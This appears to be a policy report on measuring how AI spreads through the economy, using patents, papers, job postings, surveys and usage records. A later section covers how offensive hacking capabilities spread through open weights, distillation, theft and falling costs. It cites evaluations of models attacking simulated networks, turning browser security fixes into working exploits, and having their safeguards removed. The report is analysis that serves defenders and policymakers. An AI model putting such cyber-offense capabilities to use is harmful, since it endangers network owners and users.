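Keyword searches worked well for finding papers that use AI while it was a specialist's tool. In a hypothetical field that publishes 1,000 papers a year, 50 use AI at first and 45 mention it, so a keyword search finds nearly all the papers that use it. Later 900 use AI in some way, but only the 100 whose results depend on a model mention it. The count has roughly doubled while use has risen 18-fold. If journals then require authors to disclose any use of AI, the count jumps to 900 in a single year, although nobody has changed how they work. Keyword searches then no longer distinguish a laboratory that rebuilt its research around AI from one that used a chatbot to fix grammar.

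AI also affects the number of papers. In October 2026 arXiv reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and it limited each submitter to two papers a month as a temporary response to AI. Its moderators were seeing more thin, narrow papers. The number of AI papers could therefore have doubled over those two years without any change in AI's share of research.

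Shares are safer than counts but can also mislead. Suppose 100 of a field's 1,000 papers come from groups that use AI methods. If language models help those groups write twice as many papers while everyone else's output stays the same, AI papers become 200 out of 1,100, and their share rises from 10 to 18 percent even though no other group has taken up AI. Counting research groups instead of papers would avoid this error. Reading the methods sections, as Trišović and colleagues in effect did with citation sentences, would help with the keyword problem, provided that authors cite the models they use.

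### Links from papers to patents

Patents cite scientific papers as well as other patents, so researchers can trace AI from the laboratory to a product. Matt Marx and Aaron Fuegi did much of the work of linking patents to papers, in studies published in 2020 and 2022. Li and Bu credit such research with finding scientific references in the body of a patent as well as on its front page. These links reveal industries that other methods overlook, such as drug makers in Hötte and colleagues' comparison.

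Direct links can still miss AI's influence when it passes through another field. For example, a biology paper might use AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, to predict a protein's shape. A drug company could then design a molecule to fit that protein and cite only the biology paper in its patent. Following citations two steps back would find AlphaFold, but it would also bring in patents that cited the biology paper for unrelated reasons.

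Citations from other scientists are also a poor guide to commercial use. Li and Bu matched biomedical AI papers that cite patents with similar papers that do not. Those that cite patents received fewer citations from other scientists but more from later patents. An analyst who followed only the papers scientists cite most might therefore overlook some of the work closest to industry.

### What papers show before patents do

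Cockburn's team compared AI papers with AI patents. Among papers, learning methods pulled clearly ahead of robotics and symbolic systems after 2009. Among American patents, robotics still led at the end of 2014, although patents on learning had begun to accelerate. About 71 percent of the AI patents were in computer hardware and software, while only 44 percent of the AI papers were in computer science. Both the rise of learning methods and their move into other fields were visible in papers several years before they were visible in patents.

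Evidence of AI's spread appears in papers before patents partly because patent applications are published only after 18 months, while preprints are public as soon as they are posted. Papers also cover fields such as linguistics, where researchers seldom have anything to patent.

Scientific papers provide much less timely evidence about the newest models. Codreanu and colleagues point out that publications are finished products that appear with a lag, and scientists also tend to choose older tools. Trišović and colleagues found that the average foundation model in a paper was 3.3 years old in linguistics and chemistry and 6.0 years old in physics. In 2024, nearly three-quarters of the models that scientists adopted had fewer than a billion parameters, while nearly three-quarters of the models that developers built that year had at least a billion.

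## Evidence from job postings, company surveys and usage records

Patents and papers record what people invent and discover, so they don't cover firms that only buy AI. To find those firms, economists read job advertisements, survey managers and workers, and analyse the records of companies that sell AI or process payments for it.

### Job postings for 21 emerging technologies

Firms that want to work with a new technology often have to hire people who know it, so they post jobs before those people have built anything. Goldfarb and colleagues looked for signs of a general-purpose technology in 202 million American job postings, which the data company Burning Glass collected online between January 2010 and October 2019. From the "hype cycle" lists of emerging technologies that the consultancy Gartner has published since 1995, they kept the 21 technologies that Burning Glass also tracked as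 job skills, including machine learning, robotics, cloud computing, blockchain, nanotechnology and the gene-editing method CRISPR.

Goldfarb and colleagues counted a posting towards a technology if it listed at least one skill from that technology's group. They counted it as a research job if it listed a skill in research methodology or in laboratory, medical or clinical research, and about 2 percent of postings did. They then calculated four measures for the three criteria.

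| Criterion | Measure | Leading technologies in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Wide use | Gini coefficient of all postings across industries (lower means wider) | telecommunications, robotics, cloud computing, service-oriented architecture, machine learning |
| Continued improvement | number of research postings | machine learning, cloud computing, robotics, telecommunications |
| Continued improvement | research postings as a share of the technology's postings | mostly narrow technologies, though machine learning also exceeded 10 percent |
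| Invention in other sectors | Gini coefficient of research postings across industries (lower means wider) | machine learning, followed by a group that includes cloud computing, robotics and telecommunications |

Unlike the generality index, the Gini coefficient depends on the number of industries where the technology is absent. If a technology's postings are split evenly among five industries, the generality index is 0.80 whether the economy has 10 industries or 80, but the Gini coefficient is 0.50 with 10 industries and 0.94 with 80.

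Machine learning did well on all four measures. The research share of its job postings hardly changed between 2010 and 2019 while the number of postings multiplied, so firms kept using it for research as it spread. Wide use alone is not enough to make a technology general-purpose. Service-oriented architecture, a way of building software out of separate services, ranked fourth for spread across industries but was not among the leaders on any research measure.

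Employers rarely asked for machine learning alone. In 2019, 54 percent of postings for natural language processing and 36 percent of those for data science also mentioned it. Goldfarb and colleagues therefore grouped machine learning, data science, big data, data mining, business intelligence and natural language processing into one cluster, which they judged relatively likely to be a general-purpose technology. Natural language processing, the field that produced ChatGPT in 2022, was the only one of the six that showed no signs of being general-purpose by itself.

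Machine learning would not have stood out in job postings in 2010 either. Few industries were advertising for machine-learning skills, and the commercial promise of deep learning became clear only in 2012, when it did well in an image-recognition contest. The method can therefore detect a general-purpose technology while it is spreading, but probably not before.

Goldfarb and colleagues accept that their method only ranks technologies relative to one another. One of the 21 technologies would rank first even if none were general-purpose. As with patents, there is no agreed threshold for a general-purpose technology and no confirmed set of examples to test the method against. Telecommunications, which other economists have called general-purpose, was the closest thing to a benchmark. Machine learning looked stronger in 2019, but telecommunications was already mature by 2010, when the data begin.

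Postings are also an imperfect record of work. An employer may list a skill and never hire, or list it mainly to look modern. Some technologies, such as tablets and drones, do not correspond to a job skill. The definition of a research job is also weak because two of its four skill groups concern medicine. An antenna engineer may have none of the listed skills, while a hospital statistician who uses machine learning has several. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that an undercount does not change the ranking of technologies if it affects them all equally, but this one may affect some more than others.

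### Whether postings anticipate patents

To check their measures, Goldfarb and colleagues compared them with a version of Petralia's patent indicators, which don't need citations. For each technology, they counted the patents granted each year and the patent classes those patents covered. Technologies whose postings were spread over more industries, or included more research jobs, also had more patents in more classes. Technologies with a larger share of research jobs in their postings had fewer patents in fewer classes, probably because a technology still confined to laboratories has few patents.

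They then found that postings predict a technology's patents five years later, even after controlling for its patents in the earlier year. The prediction was strongest for the number of patents and weaker for the number of classes, where it disappeared at a gap of six years. Since a patent takes about three years from application to grant, a five-year lead over grants is about a two-year lead over filing. Applications are published roughly 18 months after filing, so postings lead published applications by about three and a half years.

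The result rests on only 20 technologies observed over five years, after one was excluded because it had no usable search term. A technology's patents change little from one year to the next, so the evidence is closer to 20 cases than to 100. Goldfarb and colleagues also found the patents by searching for the same skill names they had used for the job postings. A fashionable term could appear first in postings and later in patent applications without any change in the technology itself.

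More recent postings show a wide gap between industries. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, a 2026 review by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, reports figures from Lightcast, the successor to Burning Glass. In May 2026, 31 percent of postings in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, mentioned AI or related skills, up from 10 percent in 2021. The average for all sectors was 7 percent.

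### What official surveys report

The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to 200,000 firms every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7 percent said they had used AI in the previous two weeks, and by late 2025 the share was about 10 percent, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). In November 2025 the Bureau changed the question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in "any of its business functions", which brought in uses such as drafting emails, and the reported rate rose to about 18 percent.

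The rate has kept rising under the new question, from 17.3 percent in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the two weeks to October 4, 2026. These figures come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's copy of the Census series. The Bureau then changed the wording again, because of an executive order, to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, wondered whether the new term would affect the answers. The next two surveys gave 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the new term seems to have made little difference.

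The 2025 change had a larger effect, and the effect differed by industry. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, shows the reported rate of AI use rising by 10.6 percentage points (47 percent) in professional services and 7.5 points (159 percent) in manufacturing. These figures imply that professional firms were nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI under the old question and less than three times as likely under the new one. Some of the rise was real growth, but the old question alone would have made AI use look more concentrated in a few industries than it was.

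AI use still varies widely by industry and firm size. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 39.7 percent of information firms and 33.9 percent of finance and insurance firms used AI in the survey that closed on May 3, 2026, compared with about 14 percent of retailers. By Willison's averages of the six surveys to early October, 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 to 24 percent in every size group below 50 employees.

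Official surveys in Europe show similar growth. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that the share of firms with at least ten employees that use AI rose from about 12 percent in September 2023 to about 35 percent in June 2026. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) surveyed 3,503 British businesses by telephone between January and April. The share using AI doubled from 16 to 32 percent in a year, according to Ingham's *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026). In the European Union, where Eurostat, like the ONS, counts only firms with at least ten employees, the share was 7.7 percent in 2021, according to data.europa.eu. It rose from 13.5 percent in 2024 to about 20 percent in 2025, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady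 improvement* (2025).

Firms have also become better at predicting their own adoption. TechInformed, a trade publication, describes a working paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared the AI use firms told the Census Bureau they expected with the use they reported six months later. In 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by over 25 percent, but it grew by 14 percent. In late 2025 just over 20 percent expected to use it, and just over 21 percent did.

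### Why estimates range from 18 to 88 percent

Surveys of American firms and workers in late 2025 gave very different rates of AI use. The table lists several estimates from that period, including a McKinsey figure that covers organisations in many countries.

| Survey | What the figure measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | firms using AI in a business function | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | share of employees whose firm uses AI | 32% |
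| Real-Time Population Survey | workers using generative AI at work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | share of employees whose firm uses language models | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | share of employees whose firm uses any AI | 78% |
| McKinsey | respondents whose organisation uses AI | 88% |

Allen thinks the largest cause is who the surveys count. About 95 percent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but these firms employ only about 27 percent of workers. The 0.9 percent of firms with at least 250 employees employ 56 percent. The Census Bureau's basic rate counts all firms equally, while the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty weights each firm by its number of employees. McKinsey's respondents also come heavily from large organisations. In its 2026 survey, 36 percent worked at companies with revenue above a billion dollars, according to *AI adoption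 in 2026* (Benaich, 2026).

Weighting by employment explains only 14 points of the 60-point gap between the Census and Atlanta surveys, however. When Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) weighted the Census answers this way in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the rate of AI use rose from 18 to 32 percent. Weighting cannot close much more of the gap, because only 37 percent of the largest firms in the Census survey reported using AI even in the spring of 2026.

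The rest must come mostly from differences in the questions and in who answers them. Suppose two marketing employees at a firm of 1,000 people use a chatbot every week. A senior executive who knows this may report that the firm uses AI. A bookkeeper who fills in the Census form may say no, or tick "do not know", as about a tenth of Census respondents do. A survey of the workers would find that 0.2 percent of them use AI. Allen also suggests that Census respondents may have learned to think of AI as something substantial, because the original question was about production, and that executives may now feel pressure to say their firm uses AI.

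Payment records avoid these problems of memory and pride but have others. Ramp, which handles company spending, found that 55.9 percent of its business customers paid for an AI product in September 2026. Benaich points out that this figure excludes free tools and anything bought outside Ramp, and includes subscriptions that nobody uses. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) appears to use Ramp's data but describes the result as more than half of "all businesses". Ramp's customers are probably not typical, and the Census rate for the same month was about 24 percent.

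Allen recommends using the Census survey for the share of firms that have adopted AI, the worker survey for the share of people who use it at work, and the executive survey as an upper bound on how many workers have access to it. Trends are easier to compare across sources than levels, and almost every source shows an upward trend.

Adoption rates don't measure how much people use AI. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. In the worker survey that Allen describes, 41 percent used generative AI at work, but only 12 percent had used it every day of the previous week. The ONS found that,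 among British firms with at least ten employees that use AI, 10 percent used it extensively. The average adopter used 1.6 kinds of AI technology, only slightly more than the 1.4 in 2023.

In McKinsey's latest survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40 percent of respondents from companies with revenue above a billion dollars said they were scaling up AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share at smaller companies stayed at 22 percent.

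### What developers see in their own records

AI developers can see what people do with a model without surveying them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic sorted millions of conversations with its AI model, Claude, into about 3,500 work tasks from a US Department of Labor database. Baily and colleagues used this data, the Anthropic Economic Index, to divide each occupation's share of prompts by its share of jobs. For example, if computer jobs made up 4 percent of employment and 36 percent of prompts, the ratio would be 9.

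The ratio of an occupation's share of Claude prompts to its share of American jobs was highest for computer and mathematical occupations, followed closely by scientists. Artists, engineers and teachers also had ratios above one. Occupations that account for 87.6 percent of American employment had ratios of about one or less. People therefore used Claude for many kinds of work, but most of the intensive use came from a small part of the workforce.

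Usage records show what tasks people use AI for more precisely than surveys do, but they are less precise about who those people are. A student who asks for help with a programming exercise looks like a programmer, and an accountant who asks for a spreadsheet formula may too. One developer's customers may also differ from those of other developers. If programmers prefer Claude to its competitors, the index will overstate their share of all AI use. Developers also decide which figures to publish, and their records don't cover people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

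### The case that generative AI is general-purpose

Baily and colleagues combined surveys, usage records, patents and industry examples and concluded that there is "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and an invention in the method of invention. However, they say the evidence for its potential is strong.

They rely on the surveys above as evidence of wide use. As evidence of continued improvement, they cite falling computing requirements and hardware prices. The computation needed to train a model of a given ability halved about every eight months through 2024. A $349 graphics chip could perform 0.3 trillion calculations a second in 2007, and a $299 chip could perform 15.1 trillion in 2024, so the price of a given amount of computation fell by about 98 percent.

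The evidence on inventions in other sectors is thinner. Several of the leading examples, including ChatGPT and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, come from AI developers or software companies, so they show the core technology improving or spreading within computing. Agents that handle medical paperwork and AI that predicts factory machine failures fit the criterion better, but these examples come without a count of such inventions or a comparison with another technology.

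They cite uses of generative AI in observation, analysis, communication and the organisation of research as evidence that it helps people invent. A model might fill in the blurred parts of a telescope image, for example, or draft a grant application. They also report that since 2023 about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI alongside research in their conference calls with investors. These mentions are better evidence of what executives talk about than of how laboratories work.

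Their patent evidence has a timing problem. The number of AI patents issued by the US patent office began to climb in 2018, soon after a 2017 paper introduced the transformer, and has stayed about 50 percent higher since 2019. But applications take two to three years to become patents, so inventors applied for most of the patents issued in 2018 before the paper appeared. Patents in language, speech and vision rose more than the total, which fits their account better, though those fields were already growing quickly because of earlier kinds of deep learning.

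Baily and colleagues list several reasons why productivity may disappoint. Many firms would have to reorganise to benefit, and the companies that gained most from earlier AI were often digital from the start. The productivity gains from computers came about fifty years after the invention of the transistor. Generative AI may also only replace the fading growth from earlier machine learning, leaving the overall trend unchanged.

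### How the five kinds of evidence compare

| Evidence | What it observes | How soon | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | inventions that owners choose to protect, and the earlier patents they cite | 18 months for applications, several years for citations | trade secrets, influence from openly released models, firms that only buy AI |
| Scientific papers | published research that names or cites AI | days for preprints, though the models used are often years old | company research, and scientists who use AI only to read and write |
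| Job postings | skills that employers say they want | days or weeks | staff who learn on the job, and technologies without a recognised skill name |
| Surveys | use that firms or workers report | under three weeks for the US Census survey, about yearly for Eurostat | use that the respondent doesn't know about, and usually how intensive it is |
| Usage and payment records | tasks that people bring to one product, or purchases through one company | weeks or months, when the company publishes | other companies' customers, free tools, and open-weight models on private machines |

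All five sources find AI well beyond computing but most concentrated in it. Most citations to AI patents come from a few fields, linguists and computer scientists lead in using foundation models, information firms post the largest share of AI jobs, and programmers dominate Claude's usage records. In Britain, the ONS found AI in 58 percent of information and communication firms and 13 percent of construction firms. The agreement is useful because the sources have different biases. Defensive patenting would not affect answers on a Census form, and a manager's wish to look modern would not affect a chatbot's records.

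A quarter of American firms use AI. Patent ownership looks different, with a few large computing companies owning the most AI patents, although their combined share is modest. A firm can use a technology without owning patents on it, as a factory could with electric motors, so broad adoption is poor evidence of who profits.

The sources disagree more sharply about invention. Morse and Nain's patent data link AI to invention and hiring outside information technology. The ONS, however, found that around 60 percent of British firms that use AI do so to improve existing operations, and far fewer to develop new products or enter new markets. Most executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey saw no change in productivity. The results differ partly because the sources cover different firms. Most businesses own no patents, so patent data cover the minority that invent, while a survey that counts every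 firm equally mostly covers small businesses that buy AI and use it for work they were already doing.

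## How dangerous AI capabilities spread and what trace they leave

Surveys can find a firm that buys AI to draft its invoices, and patents may reveal one that builds AI into a tractor, but neither is much help in finding out who has become able to break into a company's network. Such an ability usually appears first in the strongest models, which a few developers keep on their own computers. It reaches other people when a developer publishes a model's weights or sells access to the model, when a rival trains on the model's outputs, when someone steals the weights, or when building an equally capable model becomes cheap.

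### Open weights

In November 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Publishing weights leaves a clearer record than any other way a capability spreads, because anyone can see the date, download the files and test what the model can do. But the record doesn't show what happens after a download, when one person can copy the files to a hundred private machines.

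Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, explains that a developer who releases a model's weights can no longer monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it, and that users can remove its safeguards. The release creates no patent record, because publishing a file is not an invention. The developer may hold a patent on a training method, but nobody could tell from the patent whether the resulting model can attack a network.

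Public weights also let outsiders measure how far open models trail closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as each major open model to when the open model's weights came out. The scores come from the Progress Index, a combined measure by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release. The gap was longer for other flagship models, at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for the earlier Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

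Other estimates use different measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects figures from a research organisation that combines many tests into one index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete. AISI looked only at hacking, as did Epoch AI's Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open models |
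|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | overall ability | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | overall ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | length of tasks | about 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | overall ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro on release day | 64 days |
| AISI, July 2026 | hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | hacking | 6 to 7 months |

An open model's lag is smallest on the day it is released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release and 93 days behind by December 3, because its score stays the same as time passes. If a strong open model came out every three months, each two months behind on its first day, the lag would swing between two and five months and average three and a half, which is close to Epoch AI's averages. Raschka also notes that developers may reach a given score with private models before they release anything,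 so an ability may have existed for longer than any of these figures.

Open models lag further behind closed ones on hacking than on general ability, but the hacking gap has narrowed. AISI measured it at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Its 2026 estimate depends on the kind of test. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated corporate network, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it has only a few of them. It also thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models, since it didn't tune its set-up to get the most out of them.

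AISI calls the lag preparation time. Network defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same ability without safeguards, but a few months is not much time to fix the world's software.

### Paid access and copied outputs

Paid access spreads an ability fastest, because customers can use a new model on the day it goes on sale. It also leaves the fullest record, because the developer knows which account sent each request. The developer can also refuse a request or close an account. But the record is private, so a government learns only what the company chooses or has to disclose. Customers may patent products built on the service, but patents don't record its use in crimes such as an attack on a bank.

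A developer can also train its model on a stronger model's answers to many thousands of questions, a method called distillation. Most of the evidence is in the stronger model's logs, where the questions may look like ordinary use, especially if they come from many accounts. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable to improve Kimi K3. A company that distilled a competitor's model would be unlikely to describe doing so in a patent application.

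Distillation may copy some abilities better than others. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a collection of its models' answers would contain little on the subject. The Decoder offers this as a possible reason why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but much worse at exploiting software flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench when tested by CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models. That was still better than GLM-5.2, which had been the best open model at hacking about a month earlier. A general index can therefore make a model look closer to the frontier than it is in hacking, the skill that worries governments. It can also make a model look further behind than it is, if the developer has trained it directly on that skill.

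### Theft

Outsiders are least likely to notice the theft of model weights. The victim may find signs of an intrusion in its logs or may never notice, and it has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Sometimes the stolen copy becomes public. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers.

Thieves who stole a closed model for their own use would not post it online. They would have its abilities months before an open model caught up, as measured by Raschka's method, but no published estimate of the lag between open and closed models would change. They would also have no invention of their own to patent.

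### The falling cost of catching up

Even if every developer guarded its weights and its outputs perfectly, others would reach the same abilities later at lower cost, because training methods improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly. They first placed 179 models on one scale by combining their results on 38 tests. They then related each model's place on the scale, C, to the amount of computing in its training, F:

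C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much a model gains from more computing, and b is the quality of the training methods. Comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, which share the same methods and data, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

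The estimate is very uncertain because the value of k comes from only 12 models, all from one company, and the three generations give different values. Across them, the yearly saving could be anything from nothing to a factor of 50. The method also assumes that better training methods help small and large models equally. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate, a saving of about a factor of three a year. It also estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year because chips improve.

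To see how much the uncertainty matters, suppose a developer spends $100 million on computing for one model. If better methods cut the cost sixfold a year and better hardware cuts it by a factor of 1.3, someone else could match the model two years later for about $1.6 million. If methods cut it threefold a year, matching the model would cost about $6.6 million. The full range runs from $59 million, with no saving from methods, to about $24,000. These sums leave out salaries, data and failed experiments. But on either central estimate, after two years a medium-sized firm could afford an ability that was once limited to a few giant companies.

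Using a model gets cheaper as well. AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's open V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28 on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. In October 2026, Epoch AI used the open model GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. This worked for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A year earlier, Epoch AI had found that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match the best models within a year.

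Falling cost is the only route of spread for which patents hold a substantial share of the evidence. Chip makers patent heavily, and some developers patent cheaper ways to train or run models, though others keep such methods secret. These patents describe savings in memory or computing time, so they show that AI is getting cheaper but not which capabilities have become affordable to whom. New models and their test scores show this directly and are public much sooner.

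### The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how these routes work together. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training. The extra training made it far better at hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test of whether a model can exploit real software flaws.

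| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts to its training data | 90.5% |

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3's training data to limit misuse. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company did not want its open weights to push the limit of what AI can do in hacking. The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, and lowered its score from above that of DeepSeek's open model to below it. But they removed only 9.5 of the 57.2 points that the extra training had added to the model's score, or about a sixth.

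Hacking skill is hard to separate from programming skill. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's explanation that the model's hacking ability came partly from security material scattered through general training data and partly from security exercises in the later stage of training, where a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Moonshot removed both but kept the general coding tasks. A model that can read a large program and work out why it crashes already has much of what it needs to find a flaw that an attacker could use. It is also unclear how easily somebody could put the missing material back. Anyone can now train the published model further on whatever they like, and nobody has published an estimate of the cost.

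AISI has since tested the model on harder simulated networks with stronger defences. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it performed about as well as Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June 2026, on three of them, although neither completed the hardest one. Kimi's weights came out in November, a lag of about five months, which is in the middle of AISI's earlier range. Moonshot's cuts therefore did not keep the model much further behind than open models usually are.

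None of this history would be in a patent database today, even if Moonshot had applied for a patent on its training method the day it published the weights.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| early September 2026 | a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, reaches the overall score that Kimi K3.1 Pro later matches |
| October 23, 2026 | Moonshot offers Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and its paid service |
| November 4, 2026 | Moonshot publishes the weights and, in this example, files its patent application |
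| about May 2028 | the application becomes public, after the usual 18 months |
| about November 2029 | the first application by an inventor who read Moonshot's becomes public |
| late 2032 | the patent has received about half of its citations, if it follows the six-year pattern of older patents |

A generality index for the patent would mean little before 2032, but the ability could spread much sooner. If open models stay about four months behind, one of them will match the best closed models of December 2026 by about April 2027, more than a year before Moonshot's application becomes public. By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, the computing needed to match Kimi K3.1 Pro will have fallen about fifteenfold by May 2028.

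Apart from the delay, the application could leave out hacking, since Moonshot did not need a separate hacking invention. It would describe a better way to train models on many tasks at once, and examiners would class it under machine learning. Earlier patents have the same weakness. Google patented the transformer years before any language model could attack a network, but the transformer is also the basis of chatbots, translation and the prediction of protein shapes. An analyst could not have told from citations to the patent which uses would turn out to be dangerous.

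The spread of dangerous AI capabilities would probably show up in patents only indirectly, through defenders. Security companies have reason to patent their products, so a rise in AI-related attacks might lead to more patents on ways to detect them. But those applications would become public only after the companies' customers had already experienced the attacks.

### Abilities that depend on equipment

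Patents give more warning when an ability takes years to build after someone invents it. The warning time is the time from filing to wide use, minus the 18 months before publication. If an ability spreads four months after filing, the patent application is published 14 months too late to give any warning. If a machine takes six years after filing to develop, test and manufacture, the warning time is four and a half years.

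Makers of physical products also have better reasons to file patents. A rival can buy a machine and take it apart, so secrecy protects a machine less well than a training method. A company that needs a factory has to raise money, and patents help persuade investors. For example, an armed drone that finds its target without a radio link needs cameras, motors, batteries and a chip that can run a vision model on little power. Its developers would probably patent several of these parts before an army could buy the drone in large numbers.

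The gene-editing method CRISPR shows that how early patents reveal the spread of a capability depends on who uses it. The biochemists Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier published their paper on CRISPR in June 2012, a month after filing their first patent application. The application became public in November 2013. By then, other laboratories had been editing human cells for most of a year, because they had read the paper and already had the equipment. The patent record was therefore too late to show that biologists had the ability. It was a very early sign that medicine would have it, since regulators did not approve the first CRISPR treatment until November 2023, ten years after the application became public.

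A technology that threatens many lives tends to need more equipment than CRISPR does, which should give people more warning. But governments also have a reason to keep patents on such a technology secret. The physicist Leo Szilard applied for a British patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, eight years before anyone produced one. The patent would have been an early signal, but Szilard assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and the public could not read it until 1949, four years after the first atomic bombs. American law still lets the government order an inventor to keep an application secret if publication might harm national security. Patents on ordinary components, such as a drone's camera mount, are more likely to stay public than patents on the weapon.

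To apply this kind of evidence to AI, an analyst could skip citations and count the patents classed under both machine learning and either unmanned aircraft or laboratory automation. A rising count would suggest that companies were investing in these combinations, though most of the drones would be for inspecting crops and most of the laboratory robots for testing medicines.

Many of the abilities that worry governments depend on both software and equipment, which spread at different speeds. An AI system that designs a harmful molecule can spread as quickly as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, but making the molecule still takes a laboratory and people who know how to work in one. Patents on laboratory equipment might show years ahead that cheaper, more automatic machines were coming, but not when an open model became good enough to guide an untrained person through the work. That moment would matter more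 if skill rather than equipment was the main obstacle.

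## Which governance decisions these indicators can support

Governments could use patent indicators to decide which industries to support or regulate, to track technology across borders, or to get early warning of dangerous capabilities. The evidence can come years too late for some of these purposes but early enough for others.

Five tests help to judge each use of an indicator. The evidence has to be available before the decision is made (timeliness), include the relevant people and inventions (coverage), and be right often enough to act on (accuracy). Officials need to know what level of the indicator should lead them to act (a threshold). The indicator also has to keep working after people learn that money or penalties depend on it (resistance to gaming).

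### Funding, skills and competition

Patent evidence is best suited to decisions about public research funding. Budgets run for years, so a lag of two or three years in the data does little harm. Economists also designed the indicators to answer the main question in these decisions, whether inventors in many fields build on the technology. A low score would weaken the case for public support, though Hötte and colleagues write that it could also result from how researchers classify patents or from obstacles that keep firms from realising AI's benefits.

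Patent citations can also show whether companies use publicly funded research. Fang and colleagues estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly each type of patent owner cites the others. American companies scored 0.475 for citing research institutions. Chinese private firms scored 0.533 for citing state-owned enterprises and research institutions together, compared with 0.467 for citing other private firms. Public research therefore seems to reach industry in both countries. Much less seems to flow from industry back to American universities and institutes, which scored about 0.90 for citing one another.

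Accuracy is a bigger problem, because a funding body has to say what counts as AI. A scheme based on the keyword definition would favour robot makers, while one based on scientific citations would favour drug companies. Hötte and colleagues suggest that the keyword patents may have the most potential for public benefit, because of their breadth and less concentrated ownership. They recommend trying several definitions before drawing conclusions. The European Union's AI law defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions. None of the four patent methods is based on that ability, so a law and the statistics behind it could cover different inventions.

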